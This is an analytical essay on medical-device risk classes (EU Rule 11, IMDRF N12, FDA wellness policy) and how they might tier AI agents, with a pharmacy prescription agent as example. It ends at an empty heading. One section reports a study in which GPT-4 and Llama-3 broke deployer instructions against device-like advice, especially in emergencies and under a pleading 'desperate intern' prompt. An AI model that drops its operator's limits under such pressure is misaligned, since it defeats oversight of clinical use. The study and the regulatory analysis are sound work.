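The proposed rule takes its vocabulary from N12 and seems to be an attempt to write N12's grid out in sentences. It matches eight of the grid's nine cells if N12's categories I to IV correspond to classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and if the phrases that mention only a situation refer to software that treats or diagnoses, N12's top level of significance. The exception is software that informs decisions in a serious situation, which N12 puts in its lowest category and the proposed rule puts in class IIa.

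But the text does not contain the words "to treat or diagnose". Taken literally, "in a non-serious situation" covers every output for a non-serious condition, including one that only informs. The two readings give different classes:

| Patient's situation | Inform, on the N12 reading | Drive, on the N12 reading | Treat or diagnose, on the N12 reading | Any output, on the literal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
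| Critical | IIa | IIb | III | III, if there is a risk of death or irreversible harm |
| Serious | IIa | IIa | IIb | IIb, if there is a risk of serious harm or surgery |
| Non-serious | I | I | IIa | IIa |

COCIR lists an app that predicts migraines among the IMDRF's examples of non-serious uses. If the prediction guides treatment, the app drives a decision, and assessors who agree on all the facts could still disagree about its class. The N12 reading puts it in class I, where its maker can certify it alone, while the literal reading puts it in class IIa, where it needs a notified body.

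### Overlapping clauses and the choice of a verb

COCIR reads the rule literally. It argues that the class IIa clause covers all software for non-serious conditions, the other clauses cover the rest, and the highest-class instruction requires the higher class where clauses overlap. On this reading, no software remains in class I, even though the rule names it as the starting point.

A regulator could reply that nobody drafts a default class intending it to be empty, and that the Commission has announced the opposite aim. This legal argument is respectable and may well prevail. But assessors would still be relying on words the drafters left out until guidance or a court supplied them, and a cautious notified body might not wait for either.

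COCIR also objects to the terms "inform" and "drive". N12 describes informing as setting out options and as gathering information, without making clear whether software has to do both. Much software gives a single conclusion without listing options, so a strict assessor would say that it drives the decision, and a lenient one that it informs it. Because the class depends on the maker's stated purpose, a maker could simply write "inform", and two products that work the same way could end up in different classes.

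This is a fair criticism of the vocabulary, but COCIR exaggerates when it says that the choice of verb would decide whether software stays in class I. If class I is empty, changing the verb cannot put a product in it. If the N12 reading is right, informing and driving lead to the same class for non-serious conditions (I) and for serious ones (IIa). They lead to different classes only in critical situations (IIa and IIb), and both of those classes involve a notified body. The verb could decide whether software stays in class I if later guidance reopened that class for software that "only informs". This is possible, since the guidance would have to set a boundary somewhere.

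Its objection to "a risk of causing" seems stronger. The proposal does not specify whether the risk comes from the software's output, the disease, the situation or the whole chain of events leading to the harm. If it comes from the disease, any software for suspected stroke is in class III, because a stroke can kill. If it comes from the output, software that only displays earlier scans might not be. COCIR fears that assessors will count remote or very unusual accidents. An assessor of AI agents would face the same difficulty, because almost any agent with an email account could contribute to a disaster through enough intermediate steps.

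### COCIR's alternative: professional oversight

COCIR would drop the distinction between informing and driving and ask instead whether a health professional oversees the output. Its main proposal produces this grid:

| | Critical situation | Serious situation | Non-serious situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No professional oversight | III | IIb | I |
| Professional oversight | IIa | IIa | I |

Oversight lowers software for a critical situation by two classes, from III to IIa. This would greatly change the maker's duties for an app that looks for melanoma in smartphone photographs, one of COCIR's examples, because class III generally requires a clinical investigation and the fullest check by a notified body. Software that helps a radiologist find signs of stroke or colon cancer would also be in class IIa.

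The argument for the change is that a professional who can reject an output makes it less likely that a mistake will reach the patient. COCIR also considers oversight easier to check than the choice of verb in a statement of purpose, because an inspector can ask who reviews the output, when, and with what power to reject it. This is plausible, since an inspector can watch the workflow instead of relying on a written statement.

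The definition of oversight is less settled than the grid suggests. COCIR accepts a professional "in the loop", who approves each dose before the patient receives it, or "on the loop", who supervises the system without confirming each output, for instance by watching a dashboard for a decline in performance. COCIR also requires oversight to be timely and effective, and not merely retrospective. A dashboard shows a decline only after some outputs have gone wrong, so an assessor could accept it as supervision or reject it as retrospective. For a critical use, that decision would determine whether the software falls in class IIa or class III.

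For the pharmacy agent, the table assumes that patients have a serious condition and that a wrong renewal could cause serious deterioration but not death or irreversible harm.

| Deployment | Current Rule 11 | Commission's text, N12 reading | Commission's text, literal reading | COCIR's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Summarises | IIb | IIa | IIb | IIa |
| B. Recommends | IIb | IIa | IIb | IIa |
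| C. Renews | Probably at least IIb | IIb | IIb | IIb alone, IIa if a pharmacist's monitoring counts as oversight |

If monitoring counts as oversight, COCIR's rule gives an agent that sends prescriptions by itself the same class as one that waits for approval. An agent that renews only tablets for hay fever, a non-serious condition, is in class I whether or not anyone supervises it. A rule that lowers the class by two steps for oversight depends heavily on how well people supervise software in practice.

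COCIR presents oversight as the modern approach and cites the IMDRF's newer document, N81, which supports it only in part. N81 lists degrees of autonomy, but it also recommends deciding on a category before considering risk controls, and COCIR calls oversight a risk-control concept.

COCIR criticises the Commission for unclear drafting, but its own wording in the same paper also has a gap, presumably by mistake. Its class IIa clause covers supervised software in a serious situation with a risk of serious deterioration "or a surgical intervention". The matching clause for unsupervised software, which leads to class IIb, mentions only serious deterioration. If the main danger is an unnecessary minor operation, software supervised by a doctor is in class IIa, but no clause covers unsupervised software, so it falls back to class I. An assessor could avoid this by treating the operation itself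 as a serious deterioration.

#### A version without class III

COCIR would prefer no class III for independent software. Its fallback text puts software for a serious or critical situation in class IIb if there is no oversight and in class IIa if there is, and puts everything else in class I.

COCIR also argues from Eudamed, the EU's medical device database, which it says contained only three class III software products in April 2026. All three program implanted nerve stimulators and get their class from the implant rather than from Rule 11. COCIR infers that there is no established market for independent software as dangerous as the riskiest implants. The low count has other possible explanations. The EU was still phasing in the database, and transitional rules allow many older products to stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028 without a certificate under the current regulation. Makers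 may also have avoided class III by describing their products carefully or by not developing products that would fall into it. Or notified bodies might apply Rule 11 more leniently than its wording suggests, which would be evidence of inconsistency.

COCIR's other arguments are better. It points out that hardware for diagnosing melanoma or stroke would only be in class IIb, so the law would treat software with the same function more strictly. It adds that testing diagnostic software on existing records can produce stronger evidence than a new clinical investigation, and can be easier to justify ethically.

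COCIR's members have an interest in the outcome because hospitals buy much of their imaging and radiotherapy software for trained staff to use. Credit for oversight would therefore go largely to products like theirs and less to apps for patients. That does not make the argument wrong, but a regulator should want evidence that oversight reduces harm enough to justify two classes, and COCIR's paper contains none.

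### The doctors, the inspectors and the state of the law

The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), which represents national medical associations, leaves the Commission's proposed lower classes for software unchanged in its *Proposed amendments to the Commission’s Proposal for a targeted revision* (2026). It proposes adding a sentence that would make the medical professional ultimately responsible for clinical decisions, and another that would exempt software updates from a new assessment by a notified body if they do not materially change the risk to patients.

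The clause on updates might cover replacing the model inside a decision-support program if somebody judged the risk unchanged, but CPME does not specify who makes that judgement. CPME argues, much as COCIR does, that lighter checks are acceptable partly because a doctor remains responsible. But responsibility does not ensure oversight, because a doctor can be legally responsible for a decision without having had time to examine it.

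CPME objects mainly to other parts of the package. The Commission would exempt medical devices from most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight, transparency and accuracy, and CPME wants to keep those requirements. If the exemption were combined with COCIR's grid, device law would place software with human oversight in a lower class, but the AI Act's separate duty to make oversight possible would no longer apply.

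CPME also opposes a change that would let makers of high-risk devices rely more on clinical data from a competitor's equivalent product. It cites a 2016 cohort study in the *BMJ* as showing that devices approved through flexible European routes were 2.9 times as likely to face safety alerts or recalls as similar American ones. Because the study predates the current regulation, it supports CPME's worry about weak evidence better than it supports any view on Rule 11.

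TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, objects to the whole package. Its *Medizinprodukte* criticised the Commission for largely abolishing unannounced audits and reducing other checks. When the European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026, TÜV-Verband warned again that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Some of its members run notified bodies and would lose work if more products moved to class I, while COCIR's members would save money.

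The committee's vote does not change the law. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the Parliament would vote in December. The Parliament must then agree on a text with the member states' governments in talks that include the Commission. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026) reported in July that those talks were expected to begin around the end of the year at the earliest. The current Rule 11 applies until the talks produce a new regulation, and the Commission's wording may still change.

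### What courts have decided

Courts have also had to decide whether a program is a medical device at all. In *Snitem and Philips France* (C-329/16), decided in December 2017, the EU Court of Justice considered software that helps doctors prescribe drugs in intensive care. France required such software to pass national certification. Philips and the trade association Snitem argued that France could not add this requirement to a product that already carried the EU's CE marking as a medical device.

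The court held that software is a medical device if one of its functions uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses, even if the software does not act on the patient's body. Under this ruling, a program can contain some modules that are devices and others, such as plain storage, that are not. A pharmacy agent that checks a patient's record for interactions closely resembles the software in this case. However, the court applied the older directive on devices and did not determine a class under Rule 11.

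The Hamburg Higher Regional Court ruled directly on the class of a dermatology app in 2024. Patients used the app to send a dermatologist photographs of their skin and answers to a questionnaire, and the dermatologist made the diagnosis remotely. The maker sold the app as class I, and a competitor sued. The court placed the app in at least class IIa, because the dermatologist used the information it provided to reach a diagnosis. On this view, software can fall under Rule 11 even if it passes on information without analysing it.

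The maker had presumably regarded the app as a means of communication, which is not an absurd view, since the app leaves the diagnosis to a doctor. The Commission's revision might reopen the matter because it refers to software that "generates an output" rather than software that provides information, as the current rule does. Assessors could disagree about whether an app that forwards a photograph has generated an output.

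The Hamburg case also shows how disputes about class I come to light. No notified body checks a maker's self-certification, so an error may remain until an authority inspects the product or a rival sues. If low-tier AI agents also relied on self-declaration, a small number of recorded disputes would not prove that the declarations were correct.

### Who settles a disagreement

In the EU, a maker and its notified body may disagree about how the classification rules apply. Article 51 of the Medical Device Regulation refers the dispute to a national regulator (the competent authority), usually that of the country where the maker has its registered office. At a member state's request, the Commission can also decide how the rules apply to a particular device or group of devices, after consulting the Medical Device Coordination Group of national authorities. Many assessors first consult the *Guidance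 on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), which this group endorsed.

National authorities also consult one another about borderline products through the Helsinki procedure, which the Commission's proposal would write into law. As Osborne Clarke explains, makers, notified bodies and authorities could formally ask an expert panel for an opinion on whether a product is a device and which class it belongs to. Makers would get a new way to challenge a notified body's classification, and authorities could review devices already on sale that they think are in the wrong class. The European Medicines Agency would help the authorities coordinate.

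The power to review devices already on sale seems the most useful of these for AI agents. Makers have good reason to challenge a class that is too high but almost none to report one that is too low, so a procedure that depends on their complaints will mainly correct classes that are too high.

In the United States, companies take disputes directly to the FDA, with no private body in between. Under section 513(g) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company can ask the agency which class and requirements appear to apply to its product. The agency gives its view based on the company's description, but this does not formally classify the device. A company that thinks an existing device type is in the wrong class can petition for reclassification. The agency can also start reclassification itself when new information shows that a different level of control is appropriate.

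A single agency avoids the disagreements that can arise among 51 notified bodies, although its own reviewers may still differ. Each of its decisions can also serve as a precedent for the next product of the same type. However, everyone has to wait for the agency, and classifying every deployment of every AI agent would generate far more requests than classifying types of device.

### How often assessors disagree

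COCIR describes inconsistent classification as a serious problem, but neither its paper nor CPME's gives a rate. Court cases and complaints cannot be used to estimate one either, because they mostly involve products that are hard to classify.

Comparisons between countries offer more relevant evidence, but they do not test whether people agree when they apply the same rule. In one such comparison, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger counted medical devices based on AI and machine learning that reached the market between 2015 and 2020. They found 222 in the United States and 240 in Europe, with 124 in both, and few in the highest-risk classes. But the two systems use different criteria, so a device can be in class II in the United States and class IIa or IIb in Europe without any assessor having made a mistake.

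Such a test would be simple to design. Researchers would give several trained assessors the same product descriptions, have them work separately and compare the classes they chose. The raw percentage of matches would flatter a rule that puts nearly everything in one class, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

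Suppose two assessors each put 90 of 100 products in class IIa and 10 in class IIb, and they agree on 90 products. By chance they would agree on about 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The assessors agree on only five of the ten products that each puts in class IIb, the higher-risk class.

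The numbers are invented, but they show why a strict rule such as the current Rule 11 can look more reliable than it is. They also suggest a drawback of more proportionate rules, which is that every extra boundary between classes gives assessors another place to disagree. Such disagreement is serious when the boundary decides whether an outside body examines the product at all.

N12 and the FDA differ on the urgency of the insulin calculator's use, and that difference can change its class. COCIR, like N12, treats the situation as serious and would put the calculator in class IIb if no professional oversees it. If COCIR's assessors accepted the FDA's view and rated the situation critical, the same calculator would move to class III. Redrafting Rule 11 would not settle the disagreement, because it concerns how quickly a wrong insulin dose becomes dangerous.

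## How makers lower the class by wording and design

The FDA and the IMDRF disagree about the urgency of an insulin calculator, but neither profits from the answer. A maker, however, profits from a low class and also writes the description that determines it. A risk tier for an AI agent would have the same weakness.

A product can legitimately reach a lower class because its maker honestly reads the facts differently from an assessor, or because the maker has made it safer. For example, a pharmacy may cut its agent's connection to the ordering system and have the pharmacist enter each renewal. That change turns deployment C into B and earns the lower tier. A lower class is a problem when the maker has changed the product's description without reducing the danger. One way to check is to compare what happens to a patient after a software mistake, before and after the change. If the outcome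 is the same, the change has not made the product safer.

### WHOOP's blood pressure feature

In 2025, WHOOP added a feature, Blood Pressure Insights, to its screenless fitness band. The user calibrates the band once with an ordinary cuff, and the software then estimates blood pressure each morning from heart rate, heart rate variability and blood flow during sleep. WHOOP trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members. It sold the feature as a wellness tool, without FDA clearance.

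The FDA objected in calls with WHOOP in May 2025 and then in a warning letter dated 14 July (*WHOOP, Inc*, 2025). Under US regulations, intended use depends on the seller's "objective intent", which the agency can infer from claims, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. The FDA argued that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, so a product that gives one is for diagnosis even if its label never mentions a disease. The agency had already cleared other monitors on that basis.

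The FDA also relied on how WHOOP presented the feature. The website listed it among "medical-grade health & performance insights", and the app showed the estimate on a green, yellow and orange gauge. In the agency's view, WHOOP's disclaimers could not outweigh the design. The agency also had evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. The consultant Karow (2026) objects in *WHOOP, There It Is* that the FDA did not say how many people did so or how it knew.

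The agency's specific safety concern was that a falsely low blood pressure estimate could reassure someone who has hypertension. If a doctor then measured a high value, the patient and doctor might both blame it on nerves about the appointment, and treatment could come late or not at all.

WHOOP replied in *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature* that the 21st Century Cures Act excludes healthy-lifestyle software from the definition of a device if it is unrelated to disease. WHOOP also required every member to acknowledge that the feature was not a medical device, and added that the FDA had not questioned the feature's accuracy. In August the company refused to disable the feature, according to Bloomberg Government's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). The FDA held its position in September and warned the public about such products in *Do Not Use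 Unauthorized Devices for Measuring Blood Pressure* (2025).

#### The new policy and the closeout letter

On 6 January 2026 the FDA reversed its position on blood pressure in a non-binding policy, *General Wellness* (2026). A non-invasive sensor that reports blood pressure may now count as a wellness product if the maker offers it solely for wellness, does not present it as a substitute for an authorised device and does not steer users towards a particular clinical action. Values that resemble clinical ones need validation, but the maker's own tests can be enough. One of the policy's examples, a wrist-worn product that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure, closely resembles WHOOP's band.

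| Blood Pressure Insights in 2025 | FDA's view in July 2025 | Policy of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It estimates blood pressure | Enough to make it a device | Acceptable for wellness use, with validated values |
| The website calls its insights "medical-grade" | Part of the evidence of intended use | Disqualifies the product |
| A coloured gauge shows the estimate | Suggests a target range | No rule on colours, but diagnostic thresholds disqualify the product |
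| It carries disclaimers | Too weak to outweigh the design | Labelling has to stay within the stated wellness use |
| Some people monitor hypertension with it | Shows that the disclaimers do not work | No condition on what customers actually do |

The FDA ended the case on 17 June 2026 with a closeout letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), citing the new policy and WHOOP's changes to the feature and its labelling. The agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements for the feature "as modified". This enforcement decision leaves open whether the feature is legally a device, and it does not cover later modifications.

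WHOOP made only small changes. Karow found in January that the company seemed to have removed only the medical-grade and clinical-grade claims. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the company later moved the boundaries on the dial so that nobody would mistake them for clinical categories. The company called the changes "purely visual" in Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*.

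#### Retreat or correction

There is a good case that the FDA gave way. Less than four months after its public warning, it issued a policy that permits much the same thing, and it did so without notice or a chance to comment, according to MedTech Dive's *FDA guidance eases wearables oversight. But experts have questions about what’s next*. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had said that all Americans should use wearables, and WHOOP had appealed to him over the agency's head. The company kept selling the feature throughout. Meanwhile, Aktiia and Apple obtained clearance for blood pressure and hypertension features, though clearance does let a company mention hypertension, while a wellness product may not diagnose or monitor it.

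Others think the FDA had overreached in the first place. *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) argues that claims have long decided whether a product is a device. The FDA has separate product codes for oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, when companies sell them for sport or wellness, but the same oximeter needs clearance as a class II device for hospital use. Karow gives the example of bathroom scales, which anyone can buy even though weight is just as closely associated with diagnosing obesity. Some doctors saw little practical change. Thomas Kingsley, interviewed in *FDA signals softer stance on health devices* (Pratt, 2026), regarded the policy mainly as a formal statement of how the agency already treated such products.

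Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices* helps reconcile part of this. The law firm considers the new policy more faithful to intended use, but adds that the product as it stood in July 2025 might still not have qualified. That seems right, because a "medical-grade" claim now disqualifies a product. The FDA's argument was probably too broad when it relied on blood pressure alone, but its objection to WHOOP's marketing was sound.

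The software can still give a falsely low estimate, and the company describes no change to how it calculates the number. The redrawn dial may reassure people a little less than the green zone did, so the redesign could have lowered the risk slightly. On the public evidence, though, the new wording and dial reduced the legal burden much more than the risk.

The "inherently associated" argument may work better for agents than it did for WHOOP. People use a blood pressure figure for many purposes, so the figure alone is weak evidence of a medical one. An agent's permission to send prescriptions to a pharmacy has far fewer non-medical purposes. A regulator could reasonably treat that permission as decisive, even if the label calls the agent an administrative assistant.

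### Disclaimers and terms of use

A disclaimer is the easiest way for a maker to narrow a product's declared use. Priyanka Shah, an engineer at the safety organisation ECRI, told MedTech Dive that oximeter makers can leave the FDA's regulatory pathway by stating on the label that the product is for sport or recreation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people used oximeters to track their blood oxygen anyway, and many of those on sale had no FDA clearance.

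Makers of general chatbots also tell people not to use them for clinical decisions, but the public increasingly does, according to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* reports that clinicians do too. ECRI ranked the misuse of AI chatbots in healthcare first among health technology hazards for 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*.

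Agent companies could similarly use their terms of use to forbid risky tasks, and such clauses also matter under the EU AI Act. A company could sell an agent that logs into any website, forbid customers to use it for prescriptions or payments, and cite that clause to claim a low tier. The oximeter and chatbot cases suggest that companies would do this and that customers would ignore the clause. This is an inference, but the incentives look much the same.

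The natural remedy is to set the tier by *foreseeable use*, meaning what customers can be expected to do with the product given its design, marketing and past use. Martin and Peile (2026) similarly argue that ChatGPT Health's intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms, that it lacks real safeguards against large-scale use for other purposes, and that the FDA should regulate it as a medical device.

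The test of foreseeable use needs a limit, however, because somebody will foreseeably ask a general chatbot about almost anything. Without a limit, every such product would fall in the highest tier, and the classification would be useless to a regulator. A workable rule might count a forbidden use only if it is common or if the company does nothing to prevent it. The agent would then move to a lower tier if the company blocked the ordering websites, but not if it only forbade the use in its terms.

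### Instructions that a model does not follow

A company might argue that instructing the model to stay within the declared use works better than a disclaimer. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested this in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), using 2024 versions of two general models, GPT-4 and Llama-3.

The researchers told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office, without FDA authorisation, and that it must not replace or direct a professional's judgement. A specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, especially in an emergency, would break the rules. They then made three requests, starting with one for advice on preventive care. The second concerned an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, acute stroke or an opioid overdose. The third came from a "desperate intern" pleading for help. They ran each of the five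 scenarios five times, which gave 25 responses per model for each request, and repeated everything with a longer prompt containing 48 examples from FDA guidance.

The share of responses that gave device-like advice was as follows:

| Request | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, with 48 examples | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, with 48 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care, final answers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
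| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Desperate intern | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The zeros for the short-prompt preventive scenarios leave out device-like advice that Llama-3 gave and then quickly replaced with an apology. This happened in one of five family medicine responses and three of five psychiatry responses. In emergencies, the examples from the guidance did not help, and device-like advice appeared even without the intern's plea.

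The percentages need careful interpretation because almost any useful answer in an emergency counts as device-like, including advice to give naloxone for an opioid overdose, which a bystander may properly do. A model that followed the instruction perfectly could therefore be less helpful in an emergency. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but that is hard to reconcile with their own table of selected advice, in which Llama-3 recommends aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose. They tested only two models, outside any real clinical workflow, and newer models may follow such instructions more reliably.

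The study concerned text, so any conclusion about agents' actions is an inference. Still, the study gives regulators a reason not to accept "we told the model not to prescribe" as a limit on what an agent does. Not connecting the agent to the ordering system is a firmer limit, because the agent then cannot send a prescription however it interprets its instructions.

*How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* classes agents by their technical permissions. An agent that retrieves passages and drafts text for a human to sign is doing assistive documentation. One that writes discrete data into the electronic record or proposes orders that someone can execute looks like a medical device. An inspector can check these permissions in the settings, but they are a weaker guide to the risk of advice. The models in Weissman's study could not treat anybody, yet a frightened bystander might still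 have followed their advice, so a tier for agents that talk to patients would also need to account for foreseeable use.

### Splitting software so that only part is regulated

WHOOP's band combines a regulated product and an unregulated one. The company spent several years getting FDA clearance for its electrocardiogram feature, which records the heart's electrical activity, but marketed its blood pressure feature as a wellness feature. American law allows such combinations. Under section 520(o)(2) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA may not regulate a product's non-device functions as devices, though it may examine how they affect the device functions. EU law also allows them, as the *Snitem* case showed, and official guidance leaves the maker to identify the boundaries between modules.

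There are good reasons to allow it. A hospital system should not need a new certificate just because its maker changed the appointment screen. But customers buy the whole product. Karow points out that WHOOP offered blood pressure only in its most expensive subscription, with the cleared medical features and separately from general health monitoring. This suggests to customers that all the features in the package have similar standing.

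Agents offer more opportunities for splitting because they can pass work to each other. Suppose the pharmacy replaces its single agent in deployment C with three. One reads the notes and marks requests as suitable, another turns suitable requests into orders, and the last sends any order it receives. The first has no access to the ordering system, and the last makes no clinical judgement. A developer could plausibly claim a low tier for each agent, even though the same mistake would still send a patient the same tablets. Such splitting doesn't require bad faith, since developers often divide work among agents for ordinary technical reasons.

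A regulator could respond by classing connected agents together. It would trace every path along which one agent's output starts another without a person's decision in between, and add up the permissions on that path:

authority of the path = permissions of agent 1 ∪ permissions of agent 2 ∪ permissions of agent 3

The symbol ∪ means that the path has every permission that any of its agents has. The pharmacy's path can therefore read notes, write orders and send them, which makes it deployment C again. Even this combined list can understate the danger, because permissions that are fairly ordinary separately can be harmful together. For example, a path that can both read confidential records and send email can leak the records. Permission settings also show only what agents could pass on to each other, so an inspector would need logs to find connections that the company left out of its diagram.

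### Self-declared low classes

Under the FDA's wellness policy, the maker makes the first decision about whether its product qualifies. It answers questions about whether the product's claims concern general health, whether they link a healthy lifestyle to a chronic disease in an accepted way, and whether the product is low risk. A claim that mentions a chronic disease must use the phrase "may help to reduce the risk of" or "may help living well with". A maker that concludes its product qualifies need not send its answers to anyone, and the agency does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products to see whether they are devices.

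A company that sells similar technology as a medical device must do much more. According to RAPS's *FDA drafts guidance on cuffless blood pressure*, the agency would want to know whether the device measures continuously or on demand, and whether the user must be at rest. If the technology raised new safety questions, the company might need a De Novo request or full premarket approval.

The EU gave makers a reason to declare a low class early. Under its older directive, most independent software was in class I, and makers certified it themselves. From 26 May 2021, the Medical Device Regulation moved much of this software into class IIa or higher. But makers could keep selling products they had declared as class I before that date, at first until May 2024. A 2023 amendment extended the period to 31 December 2028 because notified bodies could not process applications quickly enough. To qualify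 for the extension, a maker had to apply to a notified body by May 2024, sign an agreement with one by September 2024 and avoid significant changes to the product's design or intended purpose.

A declaration signed on 25 May 2021 could let a maker sell software for more than seven years without an outside certificate. A rival who finished equivalent software two days later needed the certificate first. Many makers who benefited had done nothing wrong, since class I was the correct class under the old rules. But the advantage depended on a document they wrote themselves, and they would lose it if they changed the product significantly, which discouraged them from improving it.

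Rules for agents could create the same problem if they exempted existing deployments. Companies would have reason to declare many agents low-tier before the deadline and add permissions afterwards. To guard against this, the exemption could end as soon as anyone widens an agent's permissions.

Self-declaration also needs audits after release. Paragon Health Institute proposes periodic revalidation or performance monitoring for AI devices whose output is unpredictable and whose risk to patients is medium or high. This concentrates effort where harm is likely, but a product could escape these checks if its maker wrongly declared it low-risk. To catch such products, some audits would have to be random and include the lowest tier.

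Inspectors can learn whether false declarations are common by checking a small random sample. If 5% of low-tier declarations are false, inspecting 60 random deployments gives a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). But a sample that small would do little to deter an individual company. With 10,000 deployments, each would have a 0.6% chance of inspection, so penalties would have to be heavy or inspectors would have to choose some targets from complaints and logs.

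### Use that drifts beyond the label

A declaration may be true on the day of sale and become false later. US rules let the FDA partly account for this. Besides a product's claims and design, the agency can consider whether people use it, with the company's knowledge, for a purpose that its labelling and advertising don't mention (Skadden, 2021).

As an exception, the FDA will not infer a new intended use solely from a company's knowledge that health professionals use its device that way (eCFR, 2021). This protects ordinary medical practice, in which doctors may have good reasons to depart from a label. The exception covers devices that the agency has authorised or exempted from premarket notification. WHOOP's feature was neither, and the evidence against it concerned the public rather than professionals. A general chatbot that has never been through the device system would also seem to fall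 outside the exception, so its maker's knowledge of medical use could be stronger evidence of intended use.

Under the same regulation, a distributor or seller that intends a different use from the original maker's has to supply labelling for that use. But an agent's customer often changes its use without reselling it, as when a pharmacy connects a new tool for its own staff. Device law is therefore only a partial model for customers, the party most likely to change what an agent does.

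#### Approvals that nobody performs

The easiest drift to imagine is that the pharmacist in deployment B stops reading the renewals before approving them, which can happen without the agent gaining a new tool. The World Economic Forum has warned of this decay in human review, but how often it happens with agents is uncertain.

Logs would at least make it possible to look. They could record how long the pharmacist had a request open, whether the pharmacist consulted the patient's notes, and how often the pharmacist disagreed with the agent. The Utah pilot gives a rough benchmark for the last of these, because doctors there questioned about 9% of the recommendations to renew. If a pharmacist faced similar requests and reviewed them as critically, the chance of 50 approvals in a row without a question would be:

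0.91⁵⁰ ≈ 0.009, or just under 1%

Such a run would justify an inspection but wouldn't prove guilt. The pilot was small, a pharmacist would find less to question in a better agent's work, and the calculation assumes that each request is independent of the others.

People can also learn to produce a convincing log by opening every record for a few seconds before they click. It is harder to fake a test that mixes in requests with known errors, much as airport security adds images of weapons to the scans that screeners check. The system would have to stop these false requests before they reached a patient. If the pharmacist approved most of them, the regulator could assign the deployment to the tier for C regardless of its declaration.

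## Autonomy and action authority

When a pharmacist approves an agent's prescription renewals without reading them, the agent's autonomy rises because the pharmacist no longer decides whether each one should be sent. Its action authority stays the same because it could always send a prescription once the pharmacist clicked to approve it. A regulator that rated only action authority would miss this change, and rating only autonomy would put an unsupervised calculator in the same class as an unsupervised prescriber.

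### Four agents in one pharmacy

Crossing low and high autonomy with narrow and wide authority gives four agents:

| | Can only read records | Can also send prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| **Low autonomy** | Summarises one patient's notes when the pharmacist asks | Prepares a renewal and sends it after the pharmacist's click |
| **High autonomy** | Searches every patient's notes overnight and lists those whose drugs may interact | Renews prescriptions all day with nobody watching |

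Three of these agents match deployments A, B and C, and the overnight search is new. If the search misses a patient's second drug, it leaves that patient off its list, and nobody looks at unlisted patients. The patient is no worse off than before the search was introduced, unless the pharmacy has stopped checking for interactions by hand.

A rough formula separates the two properties:

expected harm = chance of a wrong action × chance that nobody stops it × harm it does

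Autonomy mainly affects the second factor, and authority limits the third. The first factor depends largely on the model and its data, so neither rating measures it.

### Autonomy as the user's role

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by what the agent's user does. The pharmacy examples are additions:

| Level | User's role | Division of work | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request | The pharmacist works through the requests and asks the agent to look things up |
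| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over any task | The pharmacist takes the complicated patients and edits the agent's work on the others |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice, and the user can't take over directly | The agent works through the queue and asks about unusual doses |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, lacks a password or needs a signature | The agent settles each case and asks the pharmacist to sign |
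| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and switch the agent off | The agent renews everything by itself |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that the agent's capability doesn't determine it. They describe how one agent would behave at each level, given the same model, tools, computer and request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At level 1, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms, while at level 5 the agent delivers a finished report with its own data analysis.

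The levels are harder to assign than they look in the table, because an agent that waits for approval can be near the bottom or the top of the scale, depending on how much of the thinking the person approving its actions still does. Deployment B looks like level 4 because the pharmacist approves each renewal, but an agent at level 1 may also suggest actions and wait for approval. If the pharmacist studies each record and treats the recommendation as a second opinion, B is closer to level 1.

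Feng and colleagues also propose a test called assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches the pass mark, it is at level 5. If it fails, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, and then more help until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level.

This test could give a dangerous agent a low level. A poor prescribing agent that sends renewals without asking might fail alone and pass only with a pharmacist's advice, which would put it at level 3. In a real pharmacy, nobody would give it that advice. The test measures how much supervision an agent needs to pass, but a regulator needs to know how much it gets in its deployment.

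#### Autonomy certificates

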